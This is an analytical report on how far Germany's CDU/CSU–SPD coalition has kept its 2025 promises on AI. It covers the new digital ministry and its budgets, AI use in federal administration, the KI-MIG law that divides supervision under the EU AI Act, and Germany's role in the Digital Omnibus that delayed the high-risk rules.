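# Germany's 2025 coalition promises on AI: the AI Act, gigafactories and the digital state

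## The coalition agreement, the new digital ministry and AI in public administration

A coalition agreement (Koalitionsvertrag) is the programme that German parties write before they form a government together. It binds them politically, but no court will enforce it. After the federal election of 23 February 2025, the Christian Democrats (CDU), their Bavarian sister party (CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD) negotiated an agreement titled "Responsibility for Germany", which they presented on 9 April. SPD members approved it in a vote, and the party leaders signed it on 5 May. The next day the Bundestag, the federal parliament, elected Friedrich Merz of the CDU as chancellor, and his government took office.

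The coalition agreement mentions artificial intelligence in its chapters on tax collection, courts, schools and industry. Its four main AI promises are to apply the EU's AI Act with little bureaucracy, to lighten that law in Brussels, to bring at least one of the EU's planned AI gigafactories (very large, mainly privately financed AI data centres) to Germany, and to use AI widely in public administration. The parties also agreed on a new ministry for digital affairs, which was to do much of the work.

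*Verantwortung für Deutschland*, the agreement between CDU, CSU and SPD, commits the partners to carry out its programme in government for the whole legislative term, which runs until early 2029. The Chancellery also checks each ministry's important projects against the agreement's goals, normally within five working days, before the ministry opens talks with other departments. But all measures in the agreement are subject to funding, under a sentence in the budget rules on page 51 ("Alle Maßnahmen des Koalitionsvertrages stehen unter Finanzierungsvorbehalt"). A government can cite a lack of money for not delivering a data centre or a nationwide software platform, but hardly for not choosing which authority supervises AI.

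### Three kinds of promise

The parties chose different verbs in the coalition agreement for different degrees of commitment, so judging whether they have kept their word depends first on the verb used in each promise.

Some sentences in the coalition agreement promise a result. One is "Wir holen mindestens eine der europäischen 'AI-Gigafactories' nach Deutschland" (we will bring at least one of the European AI gigafactories to Germany). Keeping this promise would require at least a binding decision for a German site, and a strict reader would wait for a working data centre. Lobbying hard without winning a site would not be enough. "Wir stellen sicher" (we ensure) also promises a result.

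Other sentences in the agreement promise an effort. On the AI Act, the parties wrote that they would work towards ("Wir wirken darauf hin") reducing burdens on business as the EU fills in the law's technical and legal details. The coalition could keep this promise even if the burdens stayed the same, so the test is which positions Germany took in Brussels, which amendments it proposed and which allies it found.

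The weakest verb in the coalition's AI promises is "wir prüfen" (we will examine). CDU, CSU and SPD used it for whether the EU needs to change its AI liability rules, which determine who pays when an AI system causes harm. Two months earlier, the European Commission had announced that it would withdraw its own proposal on the subject. The coalition would keep its promise if it examined the question and stated a conclusion, even if it concluded that no change was needed.

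The agreement's verbs suggest whether the parties were promising a result or only an effort, but they are not always reliable. On the same page the parties wrote that they "will adapt" the EU's digital laws. No German government can do that alone, so it is fairer to read this as a promise of effort. The parties also undertook to "ensure" that Germany applies the AI Act in a way that is friendly to innovation and light on bureaucracy, but almost any law's drafters could say the same of it. In the same sentence they promised that market supervision will not be splintered, which is easier to check, since one can count the authorities.

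### The AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024. As an EU regulation, it applies directly in every member state without needing a national law. It regulates AI according to risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who receives public benefits, must meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to disclosure requirements, and most other AI faces few or no requirements. Separate rules apply to providers of general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots.

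Under the AI Act's original timetable, the bans applied from 2 February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, most of the remaining rules from 2 August 2026, and the rules for high-risk AI in already regulated products from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, would postpone some of these duties.

Member states must set the rules on penalties, provide at least one regulatory sandbox (a supervised setting for testing), and name the market surveillance authorities that check AI systems and can impose fines. Germany did this in the KI-MIG, which has been in force since 29 July 2026.

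### The digital ministry

The agreement lists the new ministry in a single line, "Digitalisierung und Staatsmodernisierung", among the departments that go to the CDU. The coalition kept that promise on its first day, 6 May 2025, when Merz created the Federal Ministry for Digital Affairs and State Modernisation (BMDS) by decree and gave it to Karsten Wildberger, until then the head of an electronics retail group. It is less clear whether the ministry has the means to modernise a state.

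The digital ministry took over responsibility for the digitalisation of administration, broadband and mobile networks, digital identity and the federal government's IT consolidation. These tasks came from the Chancellery and the ministries of the interior, transport, economy, finance and justice, according to *Information über den beabsichtigten Einzelplan 24* (2025), a report by the Federal Court of Auditors (Bundesrechnungshof) to the Bundestag's Budget Committee. The ministry was also to take over most of ITZBund, the central IT provider for federal authorities, with a budget of about €1.6 billion. The finance ministry kept the part that runs the tax systems and was to set up a new IT provider for it.

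The handover was slow. The ministries were supposed to settle the details by 1 August 2025. Wildberger told the Bundestag on 10 July that he was still negotiating with all six, and he praised the staff for their courage to improvise (Bundesregierung, 2025). The agreements were still unfinished when the auditors reported on 1 October, and it was still unclear how much of ITZBund's money would move. Meanwhile, the digital ministry received 175 new posts towards a planned staff of about 700.

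The digital ministry's most unusual power is a right of consent (Zustimmungsvorbehalt) over other ministries' IT spending. German ministers run their departments independently, and earlier digital coordinators could advise but rarely refuse. Other departments now need the digital ministry's approval for all "significant" IT expenditure. But the exceptions are large. As the Bundesrechnungshof noted, the right does not cover the armed forces and the defence ministry, the interior ministry's security and police work, the foreign intelligence service or the tax administration. *Der Bundeshaushalt 2027 aus Sicht der digitalen Wirtschaft* (2026), from the digital industry association Bitkom, puts one defence item in the draft 2027 budget, for IT contracts and services, at €2.7 billion. That is well above the digital ministry's own budget chapter for the year.

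Bitkom nevertheless sees the ministry influencing other departments, citing its use of the consent right and efficiency gains of €1.2 billion in the draft 2027 budget. Both points call for some caution. The gains are reductions in planned spending, and they become savings only if the departments stay within the lower figures. According to the auditors, the consent right initially had thirteen posts, which is not many for reviewing the IT plans of a whole government.

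Some AI funding lies entirely outside the digital ministry's control. The agreement mentions the gigafactory twice, once in the digital chapter and once in the research chapter, as a "100.000-GPU-Programm" (GPUs are the chips that train and run AI models). The research ministry, under Dorothee Bär of the CSU, holds the federal money for it, so a digital minister who wants a gigafactory has to persuade a colleague from another party to fund it. The economy ministry has its own budget item for industrial data processing and AI, set at €88.2 million in the 2027 draft.

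The ministry acquired its budget in stages. Parliament added two headings for its running costs to the 2025 budget at a late stage. For 2026, the Budget Committee inserted a full chapter, "Einzelplan 24", during its final round in November 2025. heise online's *Bundestag Approves 4.47 Billion Euros for Digital Ministry in 2026* called it the ministry's first complete financial plan. The cabinet took up the 2027 draft on 6 July 2026, and Bitkom (2026) pointed out the same day that this was the first draft in which the government itself proposed such a chapter.

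The Bundestag has passed that budget (Bundestag, *'Das Parlament': Bundeshaushalt 2027 beschlossen*, 2026). The final vote was scheduled for 27 November (Hausding, *Ausgaben von 555,94 Milliarden Euro für 2027 geplant*, 2026). In November the Budget Committee approved €1.52 billion for the digital ministry, €72 million more than the government had requested (Bundestag, *Haushalt 2027*, 2026). The ministry's budget is less than 0.3 percent of the core budget.

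The earlier figure of €4.47 billion for 2026 includes some €2.3 billion for broadband from the special fund for infrastructure and climate neutrality, a €500 billion pot of borrowed money outside the core budget. The gap between that figure and the €1.52 billion therefore doesn't mean that parliament cut the ministry by two thirds. Bitkom calculates that, on a like-for-like basis, the ministry's core budget grew by around 6 percent in the government's draft.

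Few people dispute that Germany should have a digital ministry. Almost a year after it was founded, opposition members sent the government a long list of critical questions, which the Bundestag published with the answers. In the preamble, they wrote that they had campaigned for a digital ministry themselves and still considered a strong one right and necessary.

### AI in public administration

On page 67 of the coalition agreement, the parties promised to make comprehensive use of automation and AI ("Automatisierung und KI nutzen wir umfassend"). Nearby, they promised a "Deutschland-Stack" that would combine AI, cloud services and basic software components for federal, state and local authorities. They also said the state would become an anchor customer for the digital economy, a large and dependable buyer whose orders help young companies grow. On page 58, they promised to automate and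 speed up administrative processes, "especially" with AI.

These are all promises of a result, but the central one has no measurable target. The parties did not say how many authorities, users or procedures "comprehensive" covers, and they set no date. Their related staffing plan is more specific. Ministries and certain subordinate authorities are to cut at least 8 percent of their staff by 2029, and CDU, CSU and SPD wrote that the administration must and wants to do good work with fewer people. AI is supposed to make up part of the difference, but the cuts are planned whether or not it does.

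Under German federalism, the sixteen states (Länder) and their municipalities carry out most federal laws, so the office that issues a building permit or pays housing benefit is usually not a federal one. The agreement therefore makes the Stack available to Länder and municipalities without obliging them to adopt it. The parties also planned a constitutional amendment that would let the federation regulate digital procedures and run IT systems for others to share. The amendment would need a two-thirds majority in both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, and the coalition has no such majority by itself.

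#### The Deutschland-Stack

A "stack" is a set of software layers that build on each other. The Bundesrechnungshof described Germany's as a coordinated collection of components and services for digital administration, and put its funding at €256 million in the 2026 draft budget, up from €243 million in 2025. The money comes from the special fund and also pays for the account citizens use to identify themselves online, so not all of it is new.

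What an authority would get is less settled than the budget line suggests. Steinhage (2026), *Der D-Stack ist ein Ordnungs- und Architekturrahmen*, is a November 2026 interview with Oliver Heidinger, who heads the central IT provider of North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous of the Länder. Its headline describes the Stack as a framework for order and architecture. Such a framework can be very useful, because it lets sixteen states buy and build things that fit together, but officials can't use it directly as they would a finished product. It would keep the promise to "integrate" AI and cloud services only once authorities run actual services on it.

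According to the Bundesrechnungshof, the federal audit office, the interior ministry, which was previously responsible, often delivered central IT solutions too late and partly without regard to what federal authorities needed. The auditors advised the digital ministry to press ahead and consult the authorities early. One expensive example was the interior ministry's project for a digital identity card on the smartphone. In 2021 the ministry judged that the project would "most probably" fail, but it stopped it only at the end of 2023, after spending more than €90 million. The digital ministry has inherited most of the interior ministry's IT portfolio and promised the auditors that it would examine whether its projects are worth their cost.

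Network capacity also limits the use of AI in the federal administration. The secure network that connects federal authorities has been close to capacity for several years, and its successor, which will cost €1.3 billion, will not be ready before 2028. Central AI services for federal staff will have to run over one of these two networks.

#### Regular use, trials and announcements

The federal government was already using some AI regularly before this coalition existed. Since 2017, the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees has used software that estimates an asylum seeker's dialect from a voice recording. Before Merz took office, ITZBund had also begun building KIPITZ, a portal that lets federal staff use language models. Neither project can count as a result of the 2025 promise, but wider use of KIPITZ could count as one.

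The best-documented trial under the new ministry is a pilot of two AI tools meant to speed up planning and permit procedures, the notoriously slow process by which authorities approve projects such as bridges and power lines. The 2027 draft budget then cut funding for the platform behind such procedures from €30 million to €24 million. The industry association Bitkom found this hard to understand, since the projects were still being set up and needed a broad rollout. Bitkom's members sell to the state and have an interest in higher spending, but the objection is sound on its face, because costs rise when a successful pilot is expanded. The draft also slightly reduces funding for AI governance and basic digital services, to €77.8 million. Bitkom does report a clear increase for the digitalisation of administration overall, with central projects relying heavily on the special fund. It wants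 AI licences and computing time, which are running costs, moved into the core budget before that fund expires in 2036.

Beyond the pilots, the ministry has mostly made announcements. In spring 2026 it began to promote AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as reading an application, checking for missing documents and drafting a reply. Menhard (2026), in *Digitalministerium will KI-Agenten für die Verwaltung*, objected that agents don't fix one of the reasons digitalisation has been so slow, which is that German authorities keep their knowledge in documents and not as machine-readable data. Menhard also holds that agents work opaquely and make too many mistakes.

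The complaint about mistakes is weaker, since agents have improved quickly and an error rate measured in one year is a poor guide to the next. The complaint about opacity will last longer, because German administrative law generally requires an authority to give reasons for a written decision. Since January 2017 it has allowed fully automated decisions only where a law permits them and the official has no discretion. In many procedures an agent can therefore prepare a decision, but a person must still understand it and answer for it. The argument about data is also tied to a deadline, since a law of July 2024 requires the main federal services to be digital from application to decision within five years. Agents might help authorities meet that deadline, or might give them a reason to put off the tedious work of turning files into data.

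By August the ministry had its own software to show, Spark Workflow, which Wildberger was convinced would make administrative processes considerably faster. Stefan Kaufmann, an expert on digital administration, was not convinced. In an interview with Menhard (2026), *Das sind Annahmen, die sich schwer belegen lassen* ("These are assumptions that are hard to substantiate"), he said that the minister had left many questions unanswered. Testing Wildberger's claim would require processing times from before and after the software was introduced, ideally from comparable offices with and without it.

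Even that comparison will get harder. In a budget speech on 8 September 2026, Wildberger announced that in suitable procedures a permit will count as granted if the authority misses its deadline (Bundesregierung, 2026). Such a rule would shorten recorded processing times whether or not any office uses AI.

In November 2026 the federal government's AI task force presented its first joint roadmap for business, science and the state. Menzel (2026), in *Kein Bericht, ein Arbeitsauftrag*, summed up its aims as more computing power, capable models and, above all, widespread use of the technology. The target year is 2030, after the next regular election.

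The anchor-customer promise is the hardest of the three to judge. The agreement includes a concrete measure to support it, which would let federal authorities order innovative services worth up to €100,000 without a tender from start-ups in their first four years. The parties also wrote that the state would turn primarily to private IT providers. A ministry that presents in-house software as its showpiece does not clearly fit that commitment, unless private firms build and run much of the software. The main figure to track would be the share of federal AI spending that goes to young German and European companies.

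## The German law that implements the AI Act

On page 70 of the coalition agreement, CDU, CSU and SPD promised to apply the AI Act in an innovation-friendly way, with little bureaucracy and without fragmented market surveillance. They also promised a central service point for companies and adequate participation for civil society and trade unions. Readers can check these last two promises by looking at whether the service point exists and what rights unions and campaign groups have received. A workable test for "innovation-friendly" and "little bureaucracy" is whether Germany added its own duties to those in the EU regulation, and whether companies can get help and quick answers from the state.

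### From KIMÜG to KI-MIG

The EU gave member states until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities under the AI Act. The previous government, under Olaf Scholz of the SPD, had left an unfinished draft known as KIMÜG (from the German for "AI market surveillance act") that already gave the Federal Network Agency the central role. Merz's government understandably missed the deadline, having taken office only 88 days before it.

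The digital ministry published its own draft in September 2025. It added "innovation support" to the title alongside market surveillance, which changed the law's abbreviation from KIMÜG to KI-MIG. The government took five more months to agree on a bill. It sent the bill to the Bundesrat on 13 February 2026 as especially urgent, according to Merz's covering letter in the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026).

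Under a change to the bill, the Länder would have to supervise the AI systems of their own public bodies, a task that the Bundesrat said appeared for the first time. Bundesregierung (2026) contains the Bundesrat's 18-point opinion of 27 March and the government's reply. The state governments, which usually defend their powers against Berlin, mostly asked the federation to take work off them. They wanted the Federal Network Agency to supervise AI in products, and the option of handing over the supervision of their own public bodies by treaty. Failing that, they asked for a year to prepare. The government rejected most of these requests but agreed to examine the treaty option.

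The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) sets out the digital committee's smaller changes to the bill. The committee added a federal-state committee on AI, a non-public register of high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, and a requirement that the complaints system be easy to use. It also wrote two evaluations into the law. The government had planned one, after three years, and had mentioned it only in the explanatory memorandum. The amendments did not change the basic division of supervision. CDU/CSU and SPD voted for the bill in committee, the AfD and the Greens voted against it, and the Left abstained. The full Bundestag passed it on 11 June.

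The Länder had one more chance to stop the law, in the Bundesrat's July session. A paper for that session, available on the Bundestag's document server, recommended that the chamber call the mediation committee, in which both chambers negotiate over disputed laws, and seek a fundamental revision. The Bundesrat decided against this on 10 July in a one-sentence resolution, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The law took effect on 29 July 2026, 361 days after the EU's deadline.

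The AI Act's bans had applied since February 2025, but because of the delay, Germany went almost eighteen months without an authority that had a mandate under the Act to enforce them. The Greens complained in committee that they had called on the government in October 2025 to act.

### Who supervises what

The final text of the law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), appears in the federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt). The law makes the Federal Network Agency the supervisor of all AI systems unless it gives the job to another body. The exceptions take up most of § 2.

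| AI system | Responsible authority |
|---|---|
| General rule, for example hiring software, education, critical infrastructure | Federal Network Agency |
| Products already under harmonised EU safety law, for example medical devices and toys | The existing product safety authority, federal or Land |
| Systems directly connected with regulated financial business | BaFin, the federal financial supervisor, for the firms it oversees |
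| High-risk systems for law enforcement, migration and borders, courts and elections, outside the Länder's own bodies | An independent chamber at the Federal Network Agency |
| Systems of Land and municipal public bodies | An authority that each Land chooses |
| Media companies' systems for journalism or advertising | Media authorities under Land law |
| Systems of the federal tax and customs authorities | Federal Network Agency, but only with the finance ministry's agreement |

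In cases involving the tax authorities, responsibility passes to the finance ministry if it and the agency cannot agree within a period that the agency sets. This is odd because the ministry then judges authorities within its own portfolio.

Three cases show how the rules work in practice.

If a manufacturer builds a press with an AI system that stops the machine when a hand comes too close, the office that already checks machine safety, normally a Land authority, is responsible for the system. The government argues that nobody can judge the risk of such a system apart from the machine around it. The legal basis for this is changing, because the Digital Omnibus on AI moves machinery to a different part of the AI Act's annex, and the European Commission is to write the AI requirements into the EU's machinery rules by August 2028. The Bundestag anticipated this and ensured that machine inspectors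 can still call on the Federal Network Agency's experts. The manufacturer therefore still deals with the same office, but if it also buys software to sort job applications, the Federal Network Agency supervises that.

A bank is in a similar position, because BaFin supervises the system that scores its borrowers while the Federal Network Agency supervises the one that ranks its job applicants. The Bundesrat feared that banks and supervisors would constantly have to ask which authority was responsible for a system, and it wanted BaFin to cover both kinds. The federal government replied that the AI Act itself requires a direct connection with a financial service for BaFin to be responsible, and that BaFin would otherwise have to build up expertise far from its core work. The government has the better argument on hiring, since a biased recruitment tool does the same damage in a bank as in any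 other business. It is less clear who should supervise systems that help a bank manage its own risks. But most of these systems probably carry few duties anyway, because the AI Act's list of high-risk uses in finance covers credit scoring and the assessment of life and health insurance customers.

Who employs the officers determines which authority supervises a police force that searches video recordings with facial recognition. The independent chamber is responsible for the federal police, and a state police force answers to the authority its Land has chosen. If all sixteen state forces bought the same software, up to sixteen authorities could examine it and reach different conclusions. Before any of these authorities acts against a police force, it must let the force's superior authority comment. It can skip this step in an emergency with most other public bodies, but not with law enforcement.

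### Is supervision fragmented?

The Bundesrat warned that supervision would splinter across many Land authorities, with unclear responsibilities, diverging interpretations and repeated examinations of the same system, in a field that is short of specialists. It also noted that public bodies of the Länder and municipalities use far more AI than federal ones, so the exception in the law applies to more AI use than the rule does. In committee, the AfD counted six federal authorities and sixteen in the Länder. The second figure is probably too low, since a single Land can have separate offices for product safety, the media and its own administration.

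The government answered that the arrangement gives companies a "one-stop shop", because they keep the authority they already know, which now covers AI as well. It said the affected industries had widely asked for this. The argument is fair for a company with a single regulated product, but weaker for one that uses AI in several parts of its business. It does not apply to public bodies, where the same software can go through many separate examinations.

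For public bodies, the government relied instead on the constitution. It saw serious legal objections to a federal authority supervising Land authorities. It also rejected the Bundesrat's request to study a binding system in which one authority examines a product on behalf of all, because the constitution forbids mixed administration by federal and Land authorities. The Federal Network Agency can therefore advise a Land authority but cannot decide for it. The government conceded that differing assessments could create legal uncertainty and that delays could hamper the police.

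The constitutional point is serious, but it doesn't fully excuse the coalition. The parties knew the constitution when they made the promise. On 4 December 2025, Merz and the heads of the state governments also agreed to pool the enforcement of EU regulations, naming the AI Act as an example. Ten weeks later, the cabinet's bill spread part of that enforcement across the states.

The law contains two remedies. A coordination centre at the Federal Network Agency helps the other authorities with difficult cases and works towards uniform answers to legal questions. The centre may also set up the new federal-state committee, in which the supervisors discuss concrete cases. Both bodies can only make recommendations. These might be enough if the authorities are short of experts and welcome guidance, but a Land that disagrees does not have to follow them.

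A third route, delegation by the Länder, may matter more. The Bundesnetzagentur mentioned in its announcement on the day the law took effect that the Länder may delegate the supervision of AI systems to it (Bundesnetzagentur 2026). The KI-MIG does not expressly provide for this, and the final text omits the treaty clause that the Bundesrat had proposed. If several large Länder nevertheless found a lawful way to delegate, the number of supervisors would fall considerably.

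Data protection supervision also remains separate. The data protection authorities did not become market surveillance authorities, but the other supervisors must involve them where their field is affected, along with the Federal Cartel Office and the cybersecurity authority. A company that feeds personal data into an AI system still answers to the data protection authorities under EU data protection law. For companies that use AI, these authorities usually matter more than the Federal Network Agency, according to *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen* on the blog Dr. Datenschutz. The blog's publisher is a consultancy with an interest in the subject, but the claim is plausible because most everyday business uses of AI involve personal data and few are high-risk.

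Unlike some others in business, the TÜV-Verband, in *KI-MIG*, welcomed bringing supervision together at the Federal Network Agency and asked for it to be set up quickly. The association represents Germany's technical inspection companies, which are used to working with specialised product authorities.

The coalition has largely kept this part of its promise for companies with one regulated product, but has not kept it for the public sector.

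### The independent chamber

The AI Act requires a data protection authority, or another body that meets the same standards of independence, to supervise the most sensitive uses of AI, such as those in policing, migration and the courts. Germany chose the second option and created the KI-Marktüberwachungskammer, a three-member chamber. The president of the Federal Network Agency chairs it, and the agency's vice-presidents are the other members. They decide by simple majority, must not take instructions from anyone, and report to the Bundestag every year. They do not review whether the police were properly authorised to use a system in an individual case.

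The Bundesrat doubted that this satisfies EU law, and asked the government to consider involving the data protection authorities to avoid infringement proceedings. The Left objected in committee that the same people run the chamber and the agency. The Greens wanted a separate, independent body. The government replied in writing that it had examined the question thoroughly and that the chamber meets the requirements, but it gave no detailed reasons.

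The critics have a point, because the same three people answer to the digital ministry for the agency's ordinary AI work but must ignore it in their chamber role. The law tries to separate the roles by making agency staff answer only to the chamber's members while they work for it. It is up to the Commission and the courts to decide whether this is enough. If they found against Germany, it would have to reorganise the supervision of the most intrusive systems from scratch.

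### Bureaucracy, costs and fines

The law largely avoids adding German duties to those in the AI Act. Even the Bundesrat welcomed the attempt to implement the Act as leanly as possible and without additional national requirements. The federal government put the cost to business at zero because companies' obligations come directly from the EU regulation. That reasoning is correct, but the figure leaves out the time a company spends finding out which authority is responsible for it.

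The government expects the law to cost the state about €49 million a year, of which €33.1 million will fall on the Länder and municipalities. The Federal Network Agency needs 43 posts, the federal cybersecurity office 13 and a technical agency for the security services eight. The federal institute for occupational safety, which passes on warnings about dangerous systems to the rest of the EU, needs five. Forty-three posts is not many for an agency that is to supervise much of the German AI market, coordinate dozens of other offices and run a test facility, but the AfD cited them as evidence that the law had created a kind of bureaucratic monster. The Greens thought the resources were too small.

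The estimate for the Länder looks less reliable. The government put their one-off costs for setting up supervision of their own AI systems at €28,000, or €1,750 per Land. The Bundesrat said that this did not reflect reality and that the deadlines for the underlying survey had been too short for a sound estimate. The government stood by the figure, which it had extrapolated from the answers of Länder that account for 76.5 percent of all state market surveillance activity. But a survey of existing activity is a weak guide to the cost of a task that nobody has done before. The federal government also refused to contribute, arguing that each level of government pays for its own tasks.

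The AI Act sets the larger fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices. The KI-MIG adds fines of up to €50,000 for breaches that the EU left to national law, such as withholding documents from an authority or failing to explain to a person affected by a decision what role a high-risk system played in it. Public bodies are exempt from fines, but supervisors can still order them to change or stop using a system.

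### Civil society and trade unions

The promise of adequate participation has a counterpart in § 5 of the law, which requires the coordination centre to ensure that civil society, trade unions, business, science and the Länder have an appropriate, transparent and regular say. The law sets up no council and gives no organisation a right to be heard, so participation depends largely on the agency's goodwill. The Greens proposed an independent advisory board with its own office and budget, but CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD voted it down in committee.

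Under a Bundestag resolution that accompanied the law, the parliament's digital committee will discuss the application of the AI Act every six months with representatives of public administration, business, civil society and science. The resolution does not mention trade unions. The ten experts at the committee's hearing on 23 March did not include a union either, although Bitkom, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, the consumer federation and the federal data protection commissioner all took part. This is a noticeable gap, because the law covers software for hiring and managing workers. The KI-MIG does give employees one concrete protection by extending the whistleblower law to people who report breaches of the AI Act.

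The coalition has met the wording of its promise on participation. Whether the participation is "adequate" will depend on how often the centre consults these groups and whether it changes anything as a result.

### The service desk, the sandbox and the agency's first months

The central service point, the Federal Network Agency's AI Service Desk, was already running when the law took effect. It offers companies information on EU guidelines, help with training staff, and an online tool that gives a first estimate of their system's risk level. The agency is also the central office for complaints and forwards those that belong elsewhere. The Bundestag asked the government to review regularly whether the advice is efficient and practical, and wants the agency to develop measures of its own performance. Usage figures alone would be less useful than knowing how long companies wait for an answer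 and whether other supervisors later accept it.

Public bodies can also ask the agency whether a particular system counts as high-risk, but the ministry responsible for them must first sign an agreement with the agency and cover the costs. This seems cumbersome for a question that a small town hall might have.

The sandbox was still being planned in July. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, it will allow small and medium-sized companies in particular to develop, train and test AI systems under supervision, with help identifying and correcting risks. Under the KI-MIG, universities, research institutes and their spin-offs also get priority access. Other authorities, including those of the Länder, may open their own sandboxes.

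The Bundesrat raised two objections to the plan for the sandbox. The first was that it lacked the technical infrastructure companies would need to train and test their systems. The government replied that its estimates included the necessary funds. They put the Federal Network Agency's running costs for IT systems, the sandbox and a link to the EU database at €6.3 million a year. The second objection was that a company might face one authority in the sandbox and another once its product was on the market. The government confirmed that the usual supervisor remains responsible after the sandbox, and pointed to the authorities' duty to cooperate. A medical device maker could therefore spend months working with the Federal Network Agency and then have to convince a different authority.

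A rule on testing outside the sandbox should help companies more directly. Anyone who wants to test a high-risk system under real conditions must submit a plan to the responsible supervisor. If the supervisor doesn't answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved. This pushes the authorities to work quickly, but an understaffed office might let a risky test through because nobody read the plan in time.

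In July, Klaus Müller, the agency's president, described its new role as an "enabler" for everyone who works with AI that must also protect fundamental rights. How well it can do both depends partly on money, and the bill left the details of funding and staff positions to the annual budget negotiations. The chamber must submit its report on 2026 to the Bundestag by 31 March 2027. The government must complete its first evaluation of the whole structure by the end of January 2028 and a fuller one by July 2029, after the next regular election.

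## The promise to lighten the AI Act in Brussels

The CDU, CSU and SPD promised on page 70 of their coalition agreement to work towards lower burdens on business "im Zuge der technischen und rechtlichen Spezifizierungen des AI-Acts" (in the course of the AI Act's technical and legal specification). Two sentences later, they wrote that they "will adapt" the EU's digital laws. They promised innovation-friendly rules for industrial AI (AI in machines and factories) on page 6.

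Only the European Commission can formally propose an amendment to an EU law, and both the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, must then agree to it. Germans hold 96 of the Parliament's 720 seats. In the Council, a majority normally needs 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Germany has less than a fifth of that population, so it needs allies for any change it wants.

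### What Germany asked for

The *Hambacher Positionen zu Wirtschaft und KI*, a July 2025 paper by the CDU/CSU parliamentary groups, called for Germany to use all the leeway in the AI Act and to consider opportunities before risks. Digital minister Karsten Wildberger (CDU) also proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI by a year, months before the whole government adopted the idea.

The government sent its joint position to Brussels on 23 October 2025. According to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*, it asked for:

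- a one-year delay for both groups of high-risk systems, those in sensitive uses such as hiring (Annex III of the AI Act) and those in products that already have their own safety laws (Annex I)
- an extension of the relief for microenterprises to all companies with up to 249 employees
- an end to the separate fundamental rights impact assessment, in which certain users of high-risk AI must examine whom it could harm
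- a wider exemption for research, and new criteria for deciding which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk"

heise online warned that the second demand would free 99 percent of EU companies from many duties. This seems overstated. The relief in question lets microenterprises run a simpler quality management system, but it leaves their other duties in place.

The SPD's influence is harder to see. heise online reported weeks of intensive negotiations within the government before the paper went out, but did not name the opposing sides. The SPD ministers ended up sharing responsibility for a paper that proposes abolishing the rights assessment. The clearest difference is in tone. The CDU and CSU put opportunities first, while the government insists in its joint statements that the level of protection must not fall.

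France joined the push at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025. *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (Armangau and Genovese, 2025) reported that both governments backed easing the rules. The French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, argued that uncertainty about the AI Act was slowing innovation. The two countries together have about a third of the EU's population, so their agreement mattered in the Council.

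Germany's written comments of February 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), are more moderate than the public debate suggests. The government again asked for a 12-month delay with fixed dates. It wanted to give providers of purely industrial AI until August 2027 to label AI-generated content, but called the labelling rules important for democracy and their quick start crucial. It was also sceptical of a plan to stop collecting some information for the EU's database of AI systems, including providers' reasons for considering their systems not high-risk.

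Germany also asked for member states to get more time to name their supervisors, or for the Commission to wait before acting against those that were late. The request was rather self-serving, since Germany was late itself, and it lost most of its importance when the KI-MIG took effect in July.

In April 2026, Chancellor Friedrich Merz went further than these comments, calling for industrial AI to be taken out of the AI Act's scope as far as possible. He was opening the Hannover Messe, a large industrial trade fair, as Edinger reported in the left-wing newspaper *junge Welt*. On 21 April, the Bundesregierung (2026) gave the Bundesrat a fuller account of its demands, saying it had pressed to end double regulation in heavily regulated industries and remove certain uses from the high-risk list.

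The government also told the Bundesrat that it regularly called for the Commission to revise its guidelines on what counts as an AI system. It wants them to state that simple statistical methods, such as linear or logistic regression, fall outside the law. This request comes closest to the wording of the coalition's promise, which concerns the details of the AI Act more than its text. It also matters in practice because banks have used logistic regression to score borrowers for decades. In February Germany had proposed that any update to such guidelines should need the approval of the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

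### From proposal to law

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, the day after the Berlin summit. The main reasons it gave were that the harmonised standards, which turn the law's general requirements into technical specifications, were late, as were many of the national authorities. Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would start only after the Commission had confirmed that standards or other aids were available. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the rules would apply to sensitive uses six months after that decision and to regulated products after 12 months, with final dates in case the decision never came.

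Many governments disliked this mechanism because companies would not have known their deadline until the Commission acted. Denmark, Estonia and Ireland joined Germany in asking for fixed dates. The German industry federation BDI (2026) did too, and it wanted the EU to decide on the delay separately because it feared the rest of the negotiations would take too long. By the start of April, both the Council and the Parliament had settled on fixed dates (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

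Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission reached a deal on 7 May 2026. The Parliament approved it in June and the Council on 29 June. The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026 appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for most high-risk systems.

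| Rules | Old start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, for example hiring, education and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, for example medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| General transparency rules, for example for chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Two additional banned practices | None | 2 December 2026 |

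The last row shows that the Omnibus also tightened parts of the law. It raised the number of banned practices from eight to ten and withdrew nothing that already applied, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. During the negotiations, Spain pressed for a ban on AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent, and Ireland wanted one that also covered child abuse material.

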